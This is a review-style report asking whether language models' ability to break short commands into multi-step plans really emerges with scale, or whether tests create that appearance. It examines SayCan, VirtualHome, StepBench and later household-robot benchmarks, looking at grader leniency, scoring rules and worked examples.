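# Do language models really learn to turn a simple instruction into a multi-step plan as they grow, or do the tests make it look that way?

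## What is claimed, and how a test could produce it

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Since about 2022, researchers have also used these models as planners, which turn a person's short command in ordinary language into the steps that would carry it out. For example, the command "bring me something to clean up a spill" doesn't specify what to bring or how to get it. The model has to supply that a sponge would do, that someone must find it and pick it up before bringing it, and that the task is over once the sponge arrives. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) gave almost the same request to a model that directed a robot in an office kitchen. Its plan had four entries: find a sponge, pick up the sponge, bring it to you, done.

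Instruction decomposition means turning a short command into an ordered list of steps for carrying it out. Today's models can write such lists. It is less clear whether the ability develops as models get larger, as early reports suggested, or whether the tests made it look that way.

In those reports, scale means either a model's size in parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) or the amount of computation used to train it. The two have usually grown together. The prompt is the text a user gives the model. A worked example, or few-shot example, is a solved task that the experimenter puts in the prompt before the task the model must solve. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that the model writes before its answer.

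### Where the claim comes from

The usual definition of an emergent ability in language models comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. When test scores for such an ability are plotted against scale, they stay close to random guessing up to some threshold and then climb well above it. GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2020, showed this pattern on short arithmetic problems. Its scores stayed near zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation and rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

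Wei and colleagues tabulated the abilities they considered emergent, with the scale at which each appeared. Several entries are prompting methods that help only large models. Chain of thought is listed at 68 billion parameters for mathematical word problems. Least-to-most prompting, in which a model splits a problem into easier sub-problems and solves them in turn, is listed at 175 billion. The table also includes "instruction following", but this refers to doing a new task from a written description after extra training. Instruction decomposition is not in the table, although Wei and colleagues cite the household and robot studies of the same year as new applications of language models.

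The claim comes from those studies. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) asked models to plan household tasks such as "make breakfast". They reported that, with a suitable prompt, only the larger models could "effectively decompose high-level tasks" without further training. Calling instruction decomposition an emergent ability therefore applies a definition from one paper to an observation from another, and whether the observation meets the definition needs checking.

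One task that Wei and colleagues did classify comes close. It is called "goal step wikihow", after the website of how-to articles, and is part of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. PaLM, a Google model, beat random guessing on it at 62 billion parameters. GPT-3 did not, even with 175 billion parameters and slightly more training computation. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in architecture as possible reasons, but say that an experiment to separate them would cost too much.

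The task's name refers to a dataset that Zhang, Lyu and Callison-Burch (2020) described in *Reasoning about Goals, Steps, and Temporal Ordering with WikiHow*. One of its exercises is to choose which of four candidate steps serves a given goal. RoBERTa, a model with well under a billion parameters, chose correctly 88.2% of the time after training on about 374,000 such questions; guessing would give 25%, and people scored 96.5%. Training a model on a task differs from prompting it, but a threshold in the tens of billions of parameters evidently depends on the method of testing as much as on the task.

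### Existence, suddenness and cause

It is easy to confuse whether language models can turn a simple instruction into a multi-step plan, whether this ability appears suddenly as they grow, and whether size causes it. Recent results show that the answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to another.

*StepBench* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a set of tests built from 6,885 wikiHow procedures, such as making cake flour from all-purpose flour. In one test, a model sees only the goal and writes the whole plan, which passes if it contains no error serious enough to prevent the goal. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol passed on 92.1% of the procedures, so it is hard to doubt that the ability exists for everyday tasks. The other two questions look different when we compare models within one family, Alibaba's Qwen3. The scores below are percentages from the same paper.

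| Model | Whole plan valid | Single next step valid | Shuffled steps put in exact order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 11.2 | 64.1 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, later version | 57.3 | 68.2 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 55.0 | 67.4 | 39.8 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 66.2 | 71.5 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 73.8 | 69.7 | 48.6 |

Without the second row, the scores for whole plans look like emergence, going from almost nothing at 4 billion parameters to more than half at 8 billion and then rising steadily. The jump disappears once the later 4-billion version is included, because it scores slightly higher than the 8-billion model. Size cannot explain the gap between the two 4-billion models, though it does seem to help between 8 and 32 billion. The original 4-billion model was also nearly level with the 8-billion one at writing a single next step and at ordering steps, so it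 must have learned something about the procedures.

Scores can also rise suddenly without model size being the cause. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, describe an experiment by Du and colleagues with models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. On certain tests of knowledge and mathematics, scores stayed near chance until the training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, fell below a critical value, and then rose abruptly. Loss predicted the scores largely regardless of model size. These were not planning tests, but the example shows that a sudden rise in scores is not enough to identify its cause.

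Suddenness matters mainly for forecasting. If an ability grows smoothly, developers can test small models and estimate what a larger one will do. If it appears suddenly, a small model's failure is weak evidence that a larger one will fail. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Wei and colleagues point out that PaLM later beat guessing at 540 billion parameters without the architectural change those developers had recommended. The same forecasting problem applies to dangerous abilities. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 argument by Ganguli and colleagues that these might appear suddenly as models scale. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), some reported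 jumps, though not all, come from the choice of score.

### Knowing the routine and working out a plan

Script knowledge is knowledge of the usual steps in a familiar activity, such as ordering, eating and paying at a restaurant. A language model can learn it from training text. Even GPT-2, the small predecessor of GPT-3, had some. *What do Large Language Models Learn about Scripts?* (2021) includes a script GPT-2 generated for brushing teeth: go into bathroom, grab a brush, scrub and floss the teeth, leave the bathroom.

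Constrained planning is finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal under stated rules, including in unfamiliar settings. Suppose the sponge is in a locked cupboard, the key is in a drawer, and the robot can open the drawer only with an empty gripper. No how-to article covers this, so the planner has to keep track of what is true after each action and which actions that allows. *What's the Plan?* (2024) tested one part of this skill by giving models a description of a situation and four actions, and asking which action was possible. The models of that time struggled, although they often produced plausible-looking answers to planning problems. *Revealing the Barriers of Language Agents in Planning* (2024) also found that agents had a limited understanding of constraints, and that the goal influenced the plan less as the plan grew longer.

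Script knowledge and constrained planning need different tests. Tests built on household chores or wikiHow articles mostly reward script knowledge, and a person has to judge the plans because no program can carry out a recipe. Formal puzzles come much closer to measuring constrained planning, and they state every rule, so a program can check each action. A high score on one kind of test is weak evidence of the ability measured by the other. The word "planning" covers both abilities, which is one reason people who seem to disagree about whether language models can plan are sometimes talking about different things.

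### How a test can mislead

An evaluation artefact is a result caused by how researchers built, prompted or scored a test, rather than by what the model can do. Artefacts can raise or lower a score.

Lenient graders raise scores. For the task "Go to sleep", GPT-2 wrote the single step "Go to bed", and Huang and colleagues found that human graders sometimes accepted plans like this. Researchers can be lenient too. *What do Large Language Models Learn about Scripts?* lists among its good-quality outputs a taxi ride in which the passenger gets into the car twice and then waits for the taxi. Automatic judges may be biased toward models from the same company as the one they imitate. Rahmani and colleagues trained their judge to imitate OpenAI's GPT-5, and an OpenAI model scored highest, though they checked the judge against human annotators.

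A fixed list of actions also helps. The model in the kitchen study assigned probabilities to descriptions of skills the robot already had, rather than writing its steps freely, so it could not suggest using a vacuum cleaner that wasn't available. The worked examples in the prompt can help even more. Ahn and colleagues used 17, and in one of them the robot finds a sponge, picks it up and takes it to the sink. Given that example, a model asked to help with a spill has to connect spills with sponges and change the destination, which takes some ability but less than composing a plan from scratch.

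A model may also score well from memory, because it has read the article that a test draws on or recognises the wording of a well-known puzzle. Rahmani and colleagues checked for this with 214 procedures from articles written in 2026, after the release of 11 of their 12 models. Scores on the comprehension tasks stayed about the same, which suggests that those scores did not depend much on recall of particular articles.

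The scoring rule can affect both how capable a model looks and how suddenly it seems to improve. When GPT-5.6-sol had to put shuffled steps back in order, it matched the reference order exactly for 63.0% of procedures but scored 80.6% on a measure that gives credit for coming close. An all-or-nothing metric, which counts a plan only if every step is right, can make steady improvement look like a jump. Wei and colleagues raised this possibility themselves but thought it was at best an incomplete explanation.

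Finally, requiring a particular form of output can hide an ability. With no worked examples, the kitchen planner chose the right steps about half the time, but its score fell to 10% when Ahn and colleagues also required it to finish with "done". Hu and Frank (2024) studied this kind of effect more generally in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. For example, they compared asking a model in words which word was likely to come next in a passage with reading off the probability it gave to the correct word. Across four kinds of task, the more demanding method gave lower scores, and the loss was greatest for models with fewer parameters and less training.

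This finding matters for the claim about size because a test that requires more than the ability itself will lower small models' scores while large models still pass, and the resulting curve can look just like emergence. Tests can also understate what large models can do. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that standard prompts hid the abilities of larger models on 7.7% of benchmark problems, and that requiring short answers put them back ahead of smaller ones.

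In this report, a result is genuine if it holds when researchers vary the graders, the menu of actions, the scoring rule, the worked examples, the wording and the form of the output. Nobody can vary everything, so a result can be shown to be genuine only to a degree. The standard also applies to each question separately, so an ability may be genuine even if its sudden onset is not. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends similar checks before anyone claims emergence, including replacing exact-match scores with continuous ones and removing the worked examples. Berti and colleagues prefer a stricter standard. They consider the most convincing evidence of emergence to be a compact mechanism inside the model that causes the behaviour. By their account, most of the 137 abilities catalogued by Wei and colleagues have not yet been tested for such a mechanism.

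## Household chores in VirtualHome

Huang and colleagues concluded from an experiment in VirtualHome that only larger models can break an instruction into steps. VirtualHome simulates homes in which a character carries out activities written as short programs. Each line of a program names an action and usually an object, so "walk to living room" becomes the action WALK with the living room as its object. There are 42 actions, including open, grab and switch on.

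### The experiment

The tasks came from a collection that Puig and colleagues published in 2018. Online workers had described household activities and written a program for each. Huang and colleagues randomly chose 88 of the 292 activities for testing and used the other 204 as a source of worked examples.

A prompt contained one worked example, such as the ten steps for "Use computer", and then the name of a new task, such as "Make popcorn" or "Keep cats out of room". The model was given no how-to description and no view of the home, so it had to generate plausible steps, much as the online workers had imagined how a task would go. The models had no further training for this and could write in ordinary English.

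Huang and colleagues scored the plans in three ways. The first was executability, or whether the simulator could parse every step and allow it at that point in the plan. For example, a plan fails if the agent tries to grab milk from a fridge that is still closed. They ran the plans in seven simulated homes and averaged the results.

The second was plan correctness, or whether the plan would achieve the instruction if someone carried it out. No program could judge this for tasks such as "Entertain" or "Decorate it", so ten people recruited online answered yes or no for every plan, without knowing which model or person had written it. A plan can do well on executability and very poorly on correctness, or the reverse. A program that makes the character wander around the house runs without trouble but completes almost no task, while a sensible plan in English may contain no step that the simulator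 can execute.

The third score was an automatic substitute for the raters, based on the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of steps that two plans share in the same order, whether or not the steps are next to each other. The score divides the length of that list by the length of the longer plan. For "Go to sleep", one worker's plan has seven steps: walk to bedroom, walk to bed, find bed, turn to bed, look at bed, sit on bed, sleep. A model's plan has four: walk to bedroom, walk to bed, lie on bed, sleep. The two share three steps in order, so the score is 3/7, or 43%. Yet the shorter plan is arguably better, since the character in the worker's plan never lies down. Most tasks had only one human plan to compare with, and even two people's plans for the same task overlapped by at most 48.9%.

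### Correctness and model size

The table gives the results, in percent, for models without further training. Codex is an OpenAI model trained on program code, and GPT-Neo is an openly available model.

| Model | Judged correct | Executable | Overlap with human plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 15.8 | 18.7 | 3.2 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 29.3 | 39.4 | 7.8 |
| Codex, 2.5 billion | 63.1 | 17.6 | 15.6 |
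| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 65.3 | 29.9 | 11.5 |
| Codex, 12 billion | 64.9 | 18.1 | 17.0 |
| GPT-3, 13 billion | 49.4 | 25.9 | 13.4 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 77.9 | 7.8 | 17.8 |
| Human-written plans | 70.1 | 100 | n/a |

The largest model scored highest on correctness and the smallest scored lowest, but size predicted the order of the others poorly. GPT-Neo scored higher than a GPT-3 model almost five times its size, and Codex improved very little between 2.5 and 12 billion parameters. The standard error across raters was between 5 and 9 points, so chance could partly explain both GPT-Neo's lead over the smaller GPT-3 and the larger GPT-3's lead over people.

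If there is a threshold, it lies between 1.5 and 2.5 billion parameters, where correctness more than doubles. But the smaller model is GPT-2 and the larger one is Codex, so the training data changed along with the size, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. Training on code may have helped as much as the extra parameters, because a numbered list of short commands looks more like program code than like most web pages. A model with 2.5 billion parameters is also smaller than what most people had in mind in 2022 when they spoke of an ability that only large models have.

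Comparing sizes within a family removes some of these differences. From the smaller model to the larger, correctness rose by 28 points for GPT-3 and 13 for GPT-2, but only 2 for Codex, so size probably helped, though not in every family. Training also helped, without any increase in size. When Huang and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the 204 example tasks, its correctness rose from 49.4% to 64.9%, which closed more than half the gap to the 175-billion-parameter model.

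The result is also hard to compare with Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence, which requires small models to score close to random guessing. Nobody knows what random guessing would score here. The raters saw only the models' plans and the human ones. Adding deliberately wrong plans would have shown how often the raters accepted nonsense.

### Copied examples, lenient raters and a restrictive interface

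Small models seem to do better on executability, with the larger GPT-2 scoring highest in the table at 39.4%. When Huang and colleagues read the plans, they found that most of the executable ones from small models ignored the task and repeated the worked example. A plan for using a computer can be executable even when the task was to make popcorn. The low overlap with human plans fits this explanation.

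Copying may also have lowered the small models' correctness scores. The researchers tried many text-generation settings for each model and kept the run with the best combination of executability and overlap. Copying the example raises executability, so this rule could favour settings under which a small model copied, and raters would then have marked the copies wrong. If the researchers had chosen settings for correctness, the gap between small and large models might have been narrower.

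The largest model also relied on the examples, though less obviously. The worked example "Read book" has seven steps: walk to home office, walk to novel, find novel, grab novel, find chair, sit on chair, read novel. GPT-3's plan for "Vacuum" has the same steps with a vacuum in place of the novel, including sitting in a chair before vacuuming.

The raters introduced a different error. Some accepted the single step "Go to bed" as a plan for "Go to sleep", even though the questionnaire warned them that restating a task does not complete it. But the questionnaire also said that there were no correct answers and asked them to go by first intuition. Huang and colleagues suspect that raters fill in common-sense steps without noticing that the plan lacks them. GPT-2 benefited most, since its plans averaged about four steps, compared with nearly ten for plans written by people. But GPT-3's plans could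 be just as short. Its plan for "Wash dirty dishes" was to walk to the kitchen, walk to the sink, wash dishes, dry dishes and put dishes away. The worker's program for the same task had 26 steps, with separate instructions for scrubbing and rinsing each of two plates.

GPT-3 scored 77.9% and people 70.1%, but GPT-3 could write anything, while the workers had to build their plans in a graphical interface with a fixed vocabulary. The difference therefore doesn't show that GPT-3 plans better than people. The interface's effect is visible in the workers' plans. One plan for "Brush teeth" ends after the steps for finding and grabbing the toothpaste and the toothbrush. Puig and colleagues had already checked 100 of the human programs and judged only 64 complete.

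The same restriction explains most of GPT-3's 7.8% executability. A person can follow the instruction "microwave the chocolate milk", but VirtualHome has no such action or object. A low score here shows that the model did not know the simulator's vocabulary, but is little evidence of whether its steps were in a sensible order. Still, at most 7.8% of the plans can be both executable and correct. Huang and colleagues calculated this combined share for every model, counting a plan as correct if at least 70% of raters accepted it. Human plans reached 65.9%. Larger models did somewhat better than smaller ones, but the researchers concluded that the measure "scales poorly with the parameter count".

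### Mapping each step to an allowed action

To make the plans run, Huang and colleagues added a second, much smaller language model of about 355 million parameters. It turns a phrase into a vector, a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar vectors. Before planning, they used it to compute a vector for each of the 47,522 combinations of action and object that VirtualHome allows.

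1. The small model compares the name of the new task with the names of the 204 example tasks, and the closest match becomes the worked example. For "Apply lotion", this was "Shave".
2. The planning model suggests several versions of the next step only, in ordinary English.
3. The small model measures how similar each suggestion is to every allowed action. Each pair gets a score: the similarity plus 0.3 times the average log-probability of the suggestion, which is higher the more likely the planning model considered its own wording.
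4. The allowed action with the highest score becomes the next step. It also goes into the prompt in place of the original wording, so the planning model continues from a step that the simulator understands.
5. Planning ends when no allowed action scores well enough, or when more than half of the suggestions are empty.

With this procedure, executability rose from 18.1% to 78.6% for Codex with 12 billion parameters, while correctness fell from 64.9% to 54.9%. For GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, executability rose from 7.8% to 73.1%, and correctness fell from 77.9% to 66.1%. Neither planning model had changed, so the gains of more than 60 points in executability came entirely from what the researchers built around the models. These gains were far larger than any difference between model sizes in the table.

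Using a matched example and mapping each step as it was written also helped. Codex reached 31% with the matched example but no mapping, and 51% with mapping but a fixed example. When the researchers mapped the steps only after Codex had finished the whole plan, it could no longer adjust later steps to the mapped versions of earlier ones, and the figure was 55%.

Correctness fell for two main reasons. The small model did badly with compound steps such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", which no single allowed action covers. Plans also often ended too early, partly because VirtualHome lacked an action they needed. GPT-3's mapped plan for "Brush teeth" has four steps: find the toothbrush, turn to it, point at it and wash it. The unmapped plan included putting toothpaste on the brush and brushing the teeth.

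This trade-off between executability and correctness comes from the method and from VirtualHome's small vocabulary. The GPT-3 model trained on the example tasks improved on both measures, reaching 66.1% executability and 64.9% correctness. It had learned the vocabulary and could plan in it from the start, so it didn't need a second model to rewrite its steps.

Huang and colleagues also ran a version in which the prompt included the worker's own description of how to do the task. The description already lists the steps, which leaves the model little of the task to break into steps itself. Codex's overlap with the human plans rose from 24.7% to 32.9%, with no change in executability. Some of the earlier mismatch must have arisen because the prompt didn't specify which version of a chore the worker had in mind. A model that guessed the right version would have scored higher without planning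 any better.

### Goals that a program can check

Later researchers replaced the raters with a program. In *Embodied Agent Interface*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) wrote the goal of each task as a logical formula, which lists any actions that must happen in order and the facts that must be true afterwards. If the task is to clean a fridge, the fridge must no longer be stained. Petting a cat changes nothing in the simulator, so the formula for that task requires the action "touch". The program runs each plan in the simulator and passes it if it satisfies the formula, even if it is very different from a human's plan. The benchmark has 338 instructions for VirtualHome and 100 for a second household simulator, BEHAVIOR, where plans average 14.6 steps, compared with 8.8 in VirtualHome.

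Li and colleagues test separately whether a model can turn an instruction into a formula and whether it can plan once it has the formula, so no single score covers the whole path from a short command to a finished chore. In the planning tests, the model receives both the formula and the starting state of the home, which makes these tests closer to constrained planning than the 2022 experiment was. In one planning test, the model must produce every action. In another, it produces only the intermediate states on the way to the goal, and a search program fills in the actions between them.

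The benchmark includes two sizes of Llama 3, Meta's openly available model, which gives a cleaner comparison than the seven models of 2022. The 70-billion-parameter version did far better than the 8-billion one when it had to write every action, in both simulators, and it also did better on intermediate states in VirtualHome. In BEHAVIOR, the two were about level on intermediate states, at 21% and 22%. Size clearly helped in three of the four comparisons, but two sizes are too few to show whether the improvement was gradual or sudden.

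Xu, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Structured Self-Consistency*, tested two 7-billion-parameter models on the VirtualHome half of the benchmark. They asked each model for five answers instead of one, discarded any that broke the required format or used an action that does not exist, and kept the most common of the rest, counting answers with the same meaning as one. The next table shows the percentage of tasks in which the plan reached the goal. The first four rows are results from Li and colleagues, and the others are from Xu and colleagues.

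| Model | VirtualHome, every action | VirtualHome, intermediate states | BEHAVIOR, every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 21.3 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 59.0 | 78.4 | 34.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.1 | 89.1 | 60.0 |
| o1-preview | 65.2 | 89.4 | 81.0 |
| OpenPangu, 7 billion | 14.4 | 40.6 | n/a |
| OpenPangu, with checks and voting | 32.6 | 73.3 | n/a |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 32.5 | 58.0 | n/a |
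| Qwen2.5, with checks and voting | 35.7 | 63.0 | n/a |

OpenPangu's score for intermediate states rose by almost 33 points without any change to the model, and came close to that of a Llama model ten times its size. The comparison across studies is loose because Xu and colleagues also wrote rules into their prompts, such as that the character must be next to an object before using it, but both OpenPangu scores come from the same prompts. The model had often produced badly formatted answers, which hid much of what it could do. Qwen2.5, which already followed the format better, gained only about 5 points. Formatting was not the only problem, since both 7-billion-parameter models still scored well below the larger Llama when they had to write every action.

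Format could cause errors in the strongest models too. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, led by a wide margin in BEHAVIOR but came behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet in VirtualHome. In VirtualHome, 6.6% of o1-preview's action plans did not parse and another 11.5% named objects or actions that do not exist. It made neither kind of mistake in BEHAVIOR.

When tests check whether a plan reaches its goal, executability and correctness mostly stop conflicting. In VirtualHome, 81.3% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's action plans ran to the end and 76.1% reached the goal. For the smaller Llama, the figures were 23.6% and 21.3%. Plans usually failed because the simulator rejected a step, and the most common mistake was leaving out a step, such as standing up before walking or opening a box before taking something out. Human raters tend to excuse these omissions.

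A formula can also be stricter than a person would be. For "serve a meal", every model that Li and colleagues tested set the goal of having the chicken on the table. A human rater would probably have accepted that answer, but the formula required the chicken to be on a plate. They attribute the models' answer to the way people talk, since we say "put the chicken on the table" without mentioning the plate.

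### Models of 2025 and 2026

Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, reached the goal in 68% of the BEHAVIOR tasks when it had to write every action, according to *ReCAPA* (2026), a paper on correcting errors in long plans. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, reached it in 60%, and o1-preview in 81%.

In *HELP*, Korchemnyi, Onishchenko and colleagues (2025) try to make small models sufficient by splitting the work into two stages. The first breaks an instruction such as "Put all the stuff from the floor into the closet" into one simple request per object. The second turns each request into commands for moving, picking up and putting down. The researchers report robust performance from models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, where earlier systems had needed 100 billion or more. Both stages rely on worked examples, six in the first and five in the second, so this is evidence of what small models can do with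 substantial help.

The best evidence on the newest models comes from a benchmark in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026), which tested ten models that accept both text and images. The benchmark includes 21 VirtualHome tasks, which count as solved only if every goal condition holds at the end. It also includes 40 household tasks from ALFRED and ALFWorld, in which the model must work from images of the home. Each model had one attempt at each task.

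| Model | VirtualHome tasks solved, of 21 | Image-based tasks solved, of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 | 29 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 19 | 7 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 19 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 12 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.5, 397 billion parameters | 12 | 4 |
| Qwen 3.5, 27 billion | 11 | 4 |

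The best models now solve almost every VirtualHome task under a check that doesn't depend on a rater's leniency. This is much stronger evidence for the ability than the 77.9% from 2022, but the tests differ. The newer models could act, see the result and correct themselves over up to eight rounds, while GPT-3 had to write its plan without feedback. VirtualHome and its human-written programs have also been public since 2018, so the models may be reproducing some of them from training.

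The two Qwen 3.5 models are the only pair from the same family with published parameter counts. The larger has almost fifteen times as many parameters and solved one more VirtualHome task. Each solved 30 of the benchmark's 157 planning tasks, which also cover science experiments and navigation. Each model tried the 21 VirtualHome tasks only once, which is too little to rule out a modest effect of size. The larger model also uses only 17 billion of its parameters for any one word, so it is unclear which of the two should count as bigger. These results don't suggest that adding parameters alone would bring either model to 20 of the 21 tasks.

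The scores in the second column are a reason not to read too much into those in the first. GPT-6 Sol and Qwen 3.8 Max solved 19 of the 21 VirtualHome tasks but only 7 and 5 of the 40 image-based ones. Working from images makes the tasks harder in several ways, since the model has to find objects as well as decide what to do with them. Some failures also involved fine distinctions. In one task, DeepSeek's model cleaned a bar of soap and put it in the bathtub, but failed because the goal required the bathtub's basin, which the simulator treats as a separate object. Gemini 3.8 Flash made the same mistake, then picked the soap up again and moved it.

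VirtualHome tasks are short, too. Huang, Zhao and colleagues allowed at most 16 simulator steps per task. *Dual Exam* (2026) has 30 household tasks with checked end states, and the four solutions it demonstrates take between 65 and 108 steps.

Plans are still hardest to check when the instruction leaves most of the detail to the model. In *TGPO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a set of household tasks that range from "can you bring me a towel?" to "Clean up the house for a festival gathering". The most abstract instructions average 6.4 words and need about 20 steps. A model writes the intermediate goals in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation for actions, starting states and goals, and a conventional planning program tests whether each goal is reachable. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with this feedback did better than systems that rely on prompting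 alone, and its lead was largest on the abstract instructions. But the planning program can't confirm that reaching the goals would make the house ready for a festival, which Liu and colleagues describe as difficult to judge reliably.

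## Commands to a kitchen robot

Huang and colleagues let a model write in ordinary English and then had to translate its steps into actions that VirtualHome allowed. In the same year, Ahn and colleagues removed the need for translation with SayCan, a system that gives a language model a fixed list of things a particular robot can do and has it only rate which should come next. They tested SayCan on a wheeled, one-armed robot in an office kitchen, mostly with the largest PaLM model (540 billion parameters).

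### How SayCan picks each step

Each entry on the list is a skill, which is a short action the robot can already perform, labeled with a phrase such as "pick up the apple" or "go to the table". The system alternates between planning and acting.

1. The language model reads the worked examples, the person's instruction and the steps so far, and gives the probability of each label as the next piece of text.
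2. A second score estimates how likely each skill is to succeed from where the robot is now.
3. The program multiplies the two scores and selects the skill with the highest product.
4. The robot performs the skill, and the program adds its label to the prompt.
5. The loop ends when "done", which is also on the list, gets the highest product.

The multiplication assumes that a failed skill makes no progress, so the chance that a step helps is the chance that it is the right step times the chance that it works.

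The second score comes from a value function. During training, the robot receives a reward of 1 when a skill succeeds and 0 when it fails, so the value it learns to predict is close to the probability of success. But in the system Ahn and colleagues tested, only picking things up had a learned value function. The score for going somewhere depended on the distance, putting something down always scored 1, and "done" always scored 0.1. A separate rule blocked skills that would have no effect, such as driving to a table the robot was already facing.

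Suppose someone says "Bring me a fruit" while the robot is across the room from an apple. The scores below are invented, except the fixed values for putting down and "done".

| Situation | Skill | Language model | Possible now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the room | Pick up the apple | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.023 |
| | Find an apple | 0.30 | 0.95 | **0.285** |
| | Put down the apple | 0.02 | 1 | 0.020 |
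| | Done | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Next to the apple | Pick up the apple | 0.70 | 0.90 | **0.630** |
| | Find an apple | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| | Put down the apple | 0.05 | 1 | 0.050 |
| | Done | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Apple delivered | Done | 0.80 | 0.1 | **0.080** |
| | Find a soda | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.038 |

If the robot relied on the language model alone, it would start by trying to pick up an apple it can't reach. The second score prevents this, so the robot finds the apple first. It then picks the apple up, brings it over and puts it down. At that point "done" has the highest score, even after being reduced to a tenth. If the person had asked for two things, the same reduction would make the robot less likely to stop after one. Ahn and colleagues show one such case, where the second score kept the robot going after it delivered the first of two sodas.

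### Results on 101 instructions

Three people read each plan, and it counted as correct if at least two of them agreed that it would fulfil the instruction. Three people also watched the robot carry out the plan, and the same rule applied. In a mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, 84% of the plans were correct and the robot fulfilled 74% of the instructions. In the real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%.

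The table shows the mock kitchen results in percent. In the third column of results, the program ignored the second score and chose the skill the language model rated highest. In the fourth, PaLM wrote its plan freely and a small model matched each step to the most similar skill, much as Huang and colleagues had done. The last column shows SayCan with FLAN, a Google model with 137 billion parameters and extra training in following instructions.

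| Kind of instruction | Plan correct | Carried out | Plan correct, no second score | Plan correct, free writing | Plan correct, FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single skill | 100 | 100 | 73 | 87 | 67 |
| Reworded nouns | 67 | 47 | 53 | 53 | 60 |
| Reworded verbs | 100 | 93 | 87 | 93 | 80 |
| Steps spelled out | 93 | 87 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Depends on the robot's situation | 64 | 55 | 18 | 36 | 64 |
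| Crowd-sourced requests | 87 | 87 | 67 | 80 | 73 |
| Long tasks | 73 | 47 | 67 | 60 | 47 |
| All 101 | 84 | 74 | 67 | 74 | 70 |

There were 15 instructions of each kind, except the kind that depended on the robot's situation, which had 11, so the result on one instruction changes most of these scores by about 7 points. On long tasks, PaLM produced 11 correct plans (73%) and FLAN produced 7 (47%). When PaLM failed on a long task, it had usually chosen "done" too early, for example after bringing one object instead of two.

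PaLM seems to have had more trouble working out which object a person meant than breaking a request into steps. It planned correctly for 93% of requests like "Pick up the apple and move it to the trash", which spell out most of the plan, and for 100% of requests like "compost the apple", which leave the steps to the model. It did worse when the person described the object indirectly, as in "something that is not a fruit" or a drink with caffeine.

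### What the model contributed

The robot needed the language model. When Ahn and colleagues fed each whole instruction straight to the program that controls the arm, it completed none of the 101 instructions. Matching the instruction to the most similar skill, or sequence of skills, worked for 60% of the single-skill requests and for nothing else. When someone who had just exercised asked for a drink and a snack, the robot relied on PaLM to connect the request with water and an apple.

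The second score added 17 correct plans to the 68 that PaLM's own ratings produced. Five of the 17 were for instructions that depended on the situation, such as putting a can on the far counter when the robot may already be holding it. Without the second score, PaLM planned 18% of such instructions correctly, but it had no camera image or description of the room, so this is not evidence of poor planning. On long tasks, where breaking an instruction into steps matters most, the second score added only one correct plan.

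The skill list limited plans to steps the robot could attempt. It also determined how far the model had to break down an instruction. If "bring me an apple" were a skill, there would be nothing to plan. *UniETP* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) varies how much each skill covers in a benchmark of more than 500 household tasks across four simulators. At the easiest level, a model can heat a potato with one command. At the harder levels, it has to open the microwave, put the potato in, close the door and switch it on. The models also get less information as the levels get harder, from a list of every object in the home to a list of rooms.

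The worked examples also contributed a lot. Ahn and colleagues tested different numbers of examples on 50 instructions, with a text simulator in place of the robot. Without examples, PaLM scored 52%, or 10% if it had to finish with "done". One example raised these scores to 74% and 64%, four raised them to 84% and 82%, and the full prompt of 17 raised both to 88%. The first example therefore mostly taught the model how to stop. Even the 52% included some outside help, because the simulator generated its second scores from the correct solution and some distractors.

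Besides the sponge example, at least one other was close to the test. One of the 15 long tasks was to throw away an apple and bring a coke, and PaLM could get that right by replacing the objects in an example about throwing away a finished drink and bringing a mountain dew.

### Does the score jump with size?

Ahn and colleagues compared three sizes of PaLM, but only in the free-writing version, without the second score. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) made a wider comparison in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave several families of models 120 instructions from the SayCan project, again with no robot and no value function. The prompt listed the objects and locations, and the models wrote plans using commands for finding, picking up and putting down.

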